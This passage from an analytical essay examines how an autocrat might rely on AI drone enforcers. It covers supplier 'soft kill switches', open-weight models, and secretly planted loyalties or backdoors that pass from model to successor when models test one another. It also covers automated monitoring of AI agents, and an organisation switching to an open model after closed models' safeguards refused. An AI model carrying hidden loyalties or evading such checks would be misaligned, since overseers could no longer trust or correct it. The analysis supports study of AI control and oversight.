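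She also warns of a "soft kill switch", by which a supplier slows a model's responses or quietly makes it less accurate, and can plausibly deny it. If only one supplier made its model less accurate, a vote would give the ruler some protection, since that model's answers would begin to differ from those of the other two. But a fleet that waited for all three votes would still be as slow as the slowest model.

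A safer combination would be one American model, one Chinese and one local, because neither foreign government could then stop more than one of the three. This may be hard to arrange. After G42's promise to divest from Huawei, Washington might object to an American model being used in the same palace guard as a Chinese one.

Switching suppliers has at least become easier. According to the opinion article in Gulf News, a small team can now leave a supplier in a few weeks, a job that once took a large team a long quarter. Even a few weeks is much longer than a coup, so a second supplier is useful in a crisis only if its model is already running.

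### Models that nobody can take back

A ruler can avoid a foreign cutoff by running his own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Open models may also do work that closed models refuse. According to @IT's Japanese report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, during a cyberattack after closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help.

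The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

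Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry estimated six to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

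A six-month delay would hardly affect a drone's ability to patrol a street, but it could matter a great deal if an enemy used the newest closed model to break into the network that controls the drones.

Few drones could carry the chips needed to run one of these models. Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, lists at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on another index. A ruler would have to choose between putting a much weaker model on each drone and running a strong one in a data centre, which the drones could reach only while their radio link worked.

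### What comes with the download

Gupta compares buying foreign AI with India's purchase of French Rafale fighter jets. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French authorisation to fit its own weapons. An open-weight model gives a ruler more freedom because his staff can alter it without permission. But they still don't know what its developer trained it to prioritise, and their fine-tuning may leave some of those priorities in place.

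The training data would help them find out, but developers rarely publish all of it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the complete data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes an exception in Switzerland, where a public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code.

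A published model gives a ruler some protection, because thousands of researchers can examine it and any of them might find a loyalty that the developer had planted. Every customer also gets the same file, which makes it harder to target one ruler, though a trigger that named his country or his generals could still do so. However, his enemies can download the model too and spend months looking for situations that confuse it. Fine-tuning would make his copy different from theirs, but nobody outside the ministry would examine the changes.

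The ministry's staff therefore become more important. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out that organisations that run their own models become responsible for infrastructure, cybersecurity and updates. Many find this difficult. Tech.eu reported that in Mozilla's survey of developers, 51 per cent of those using open models got them into production, compared with 63 per cent of those using closed ones.

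A ruler also can't count on new open models. Meta, which published its Llama models, has moved to a closed one, Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, according to @IT. A dictator could ignore a licence, but he can't download unpublished weights. The model he already has would fall further behind each year unless his own engineers could improve it.

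### Simpler machines

The ministry could do some of the work without a large model. A barrier that closes a bridge at curfew needs only a clock and a few lines of code, and a programmer can check every line. The program in the missile experiment is more complicated but still much easier to check than a model. It tests 15 conditions and combines the results according to fixed settings. Fifteen yes-or-no results can combine in only 32,768 ways, so an inspector could try all of them for any given group of settings.

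Simple programs can still contain mistakes. The errors in the original 1986 experiment were mostly in the geometry that determined whether each condition held, and the AI agents' versions also failed on inputs that their first 200 tests had missed. But a programmer can trace such an error to a line of code and correct it, which nobody can do with a model's disposition.

A simple machine is also of limited use, because it can't tell a plotter from a commuter. That inability makes it safer for the ruler, as it does with Egorov and Sonin's dull vizier. A bridge barrier can't choose to help a general, but it will open for anyone who has the code. The ruler therefore worries about who holds the codes and who decides where to send the machine, rather than about what the machine would prefer.

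He could combine the two kinds of machine, using a large model to choose targets and a simple device to limit what the weapon can do. For example, the device could lock the gun whenever the drone came within a kilometre of the palace, and his programmers could verify that it worked. The drones then couldn't shoot him at home, whatever targets the model chose, but they couldn't defend the palace either.

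### A person who approves every shot

A ruler could require a person to approve each use of force, which would stop a faulty or disloyal model from firing on its own. If he spent ten seconds on each decision, reviewing 5,000 curfew violations in one night would take him about 14 hours, so he would have to delegate the job to people he trusted.

A dictator would need far fewer drone supervisors than soldiers. If one person can supervise 100 drones, 100 people can supervise 10,000, and Asad could have found 100 people among his relatives and their friends. For a dictator, this is the best argument for human approval, because it eases the shortage of loyal men that Quinlivan described without leaving everything to the machines.

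Requiring human approval makes the drones less likely to attack the ruler but more likely to fail to defend him, because it brings back the old dependence on whether people will obey. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal and the approver has a 10 per cent chance, independently. The drones can attack the ruler only if both are disloyal, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent. They can defend him only if both are loyal, so the chance that they fail is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5 per cent. Without an approver, each risk would be 5 per cent.

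An approver who isn't on the street also sees only what the system shows him. If it describes a man with an umbrella as a man with a rifle, the approver may agree in good faith. He could ask for the raw video, but that takes time, and after thousands of correct descriptions he will probably stop asking.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how little of the agents' work people can review case by case. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. A machine police force of similar size could have people approve every shot,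 since shots are rare, but probably not every search, identity check or arrest that might lead to one.

### When models do the engineers' work

If AI could build and maintain the enforcers, the ruler might be able to dismiss the engineers. AI already does much of this kind of work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work.

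Anthropic has also said that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured. A fully autonomous model would identify a problem, work out, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without help. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and are based on internal records such as chat messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI had done.

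Models' test scores have also risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But repeating an experiment is much easier than deciding which one to run, and a ruler's engineers would face problems that no paper had described.

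People also still have to check the results. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI did 90 per cent of a job instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their usual speed, the job would be only ten times faster. A company in a hurry will be tempted to have AI do the reviewing too, and so would a ruler who distrusted his reviewers.

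Even partial automation would reduce the number of people he has to trust. If AI let him replace his 30 engineers with five, each disloyal with probability 0.01, the risk that at least two were disloyal would fall from 3.6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But the remaining five would be much harder to replace, which would strengthen their bargaining position. He would also depend on the model doing the other 25 jobs. If it were a rented American model, Washington could stop his repairs and updates with the same kind of order that suspended Fable 5.

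Suppose the ruler goes further and dismisses all the engineers. People built and tested the first model, but it trains and tests the second, and the second trains and tests the third. The ruler's only evidence that the third model is loyal comes from the second model's tests, and the only evidence for the second comes from the first's. A secret loyalty in the first model could pass to each later one, as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor, and the ruler would have no engineers left to bribe or question.

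This can go wrong even if no one plants a fault. If each monthly update had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault that the previous version missed, the chance of at least one such fault over five years would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an earlier model would miss some of its successor's faults. They had some models grade other models' answers and compared the grades with the correct answers. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones. An older model that would obey the defence minister in some confused situation would therefore probably approve a successor that did the same. It might also reject a successor that had correctly learned to obey the president.

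The ruler could have another company's model examine each new version, or use an old version that people had once inspected. But the outside model would add another supplier for him to trust, and the old version would become less able to judge its successors as they grew more capable. He could also keep a few engineers to examine the new versions. They would need enough practice to do it well, but the models would be doing most of the work that used to give them that practice.
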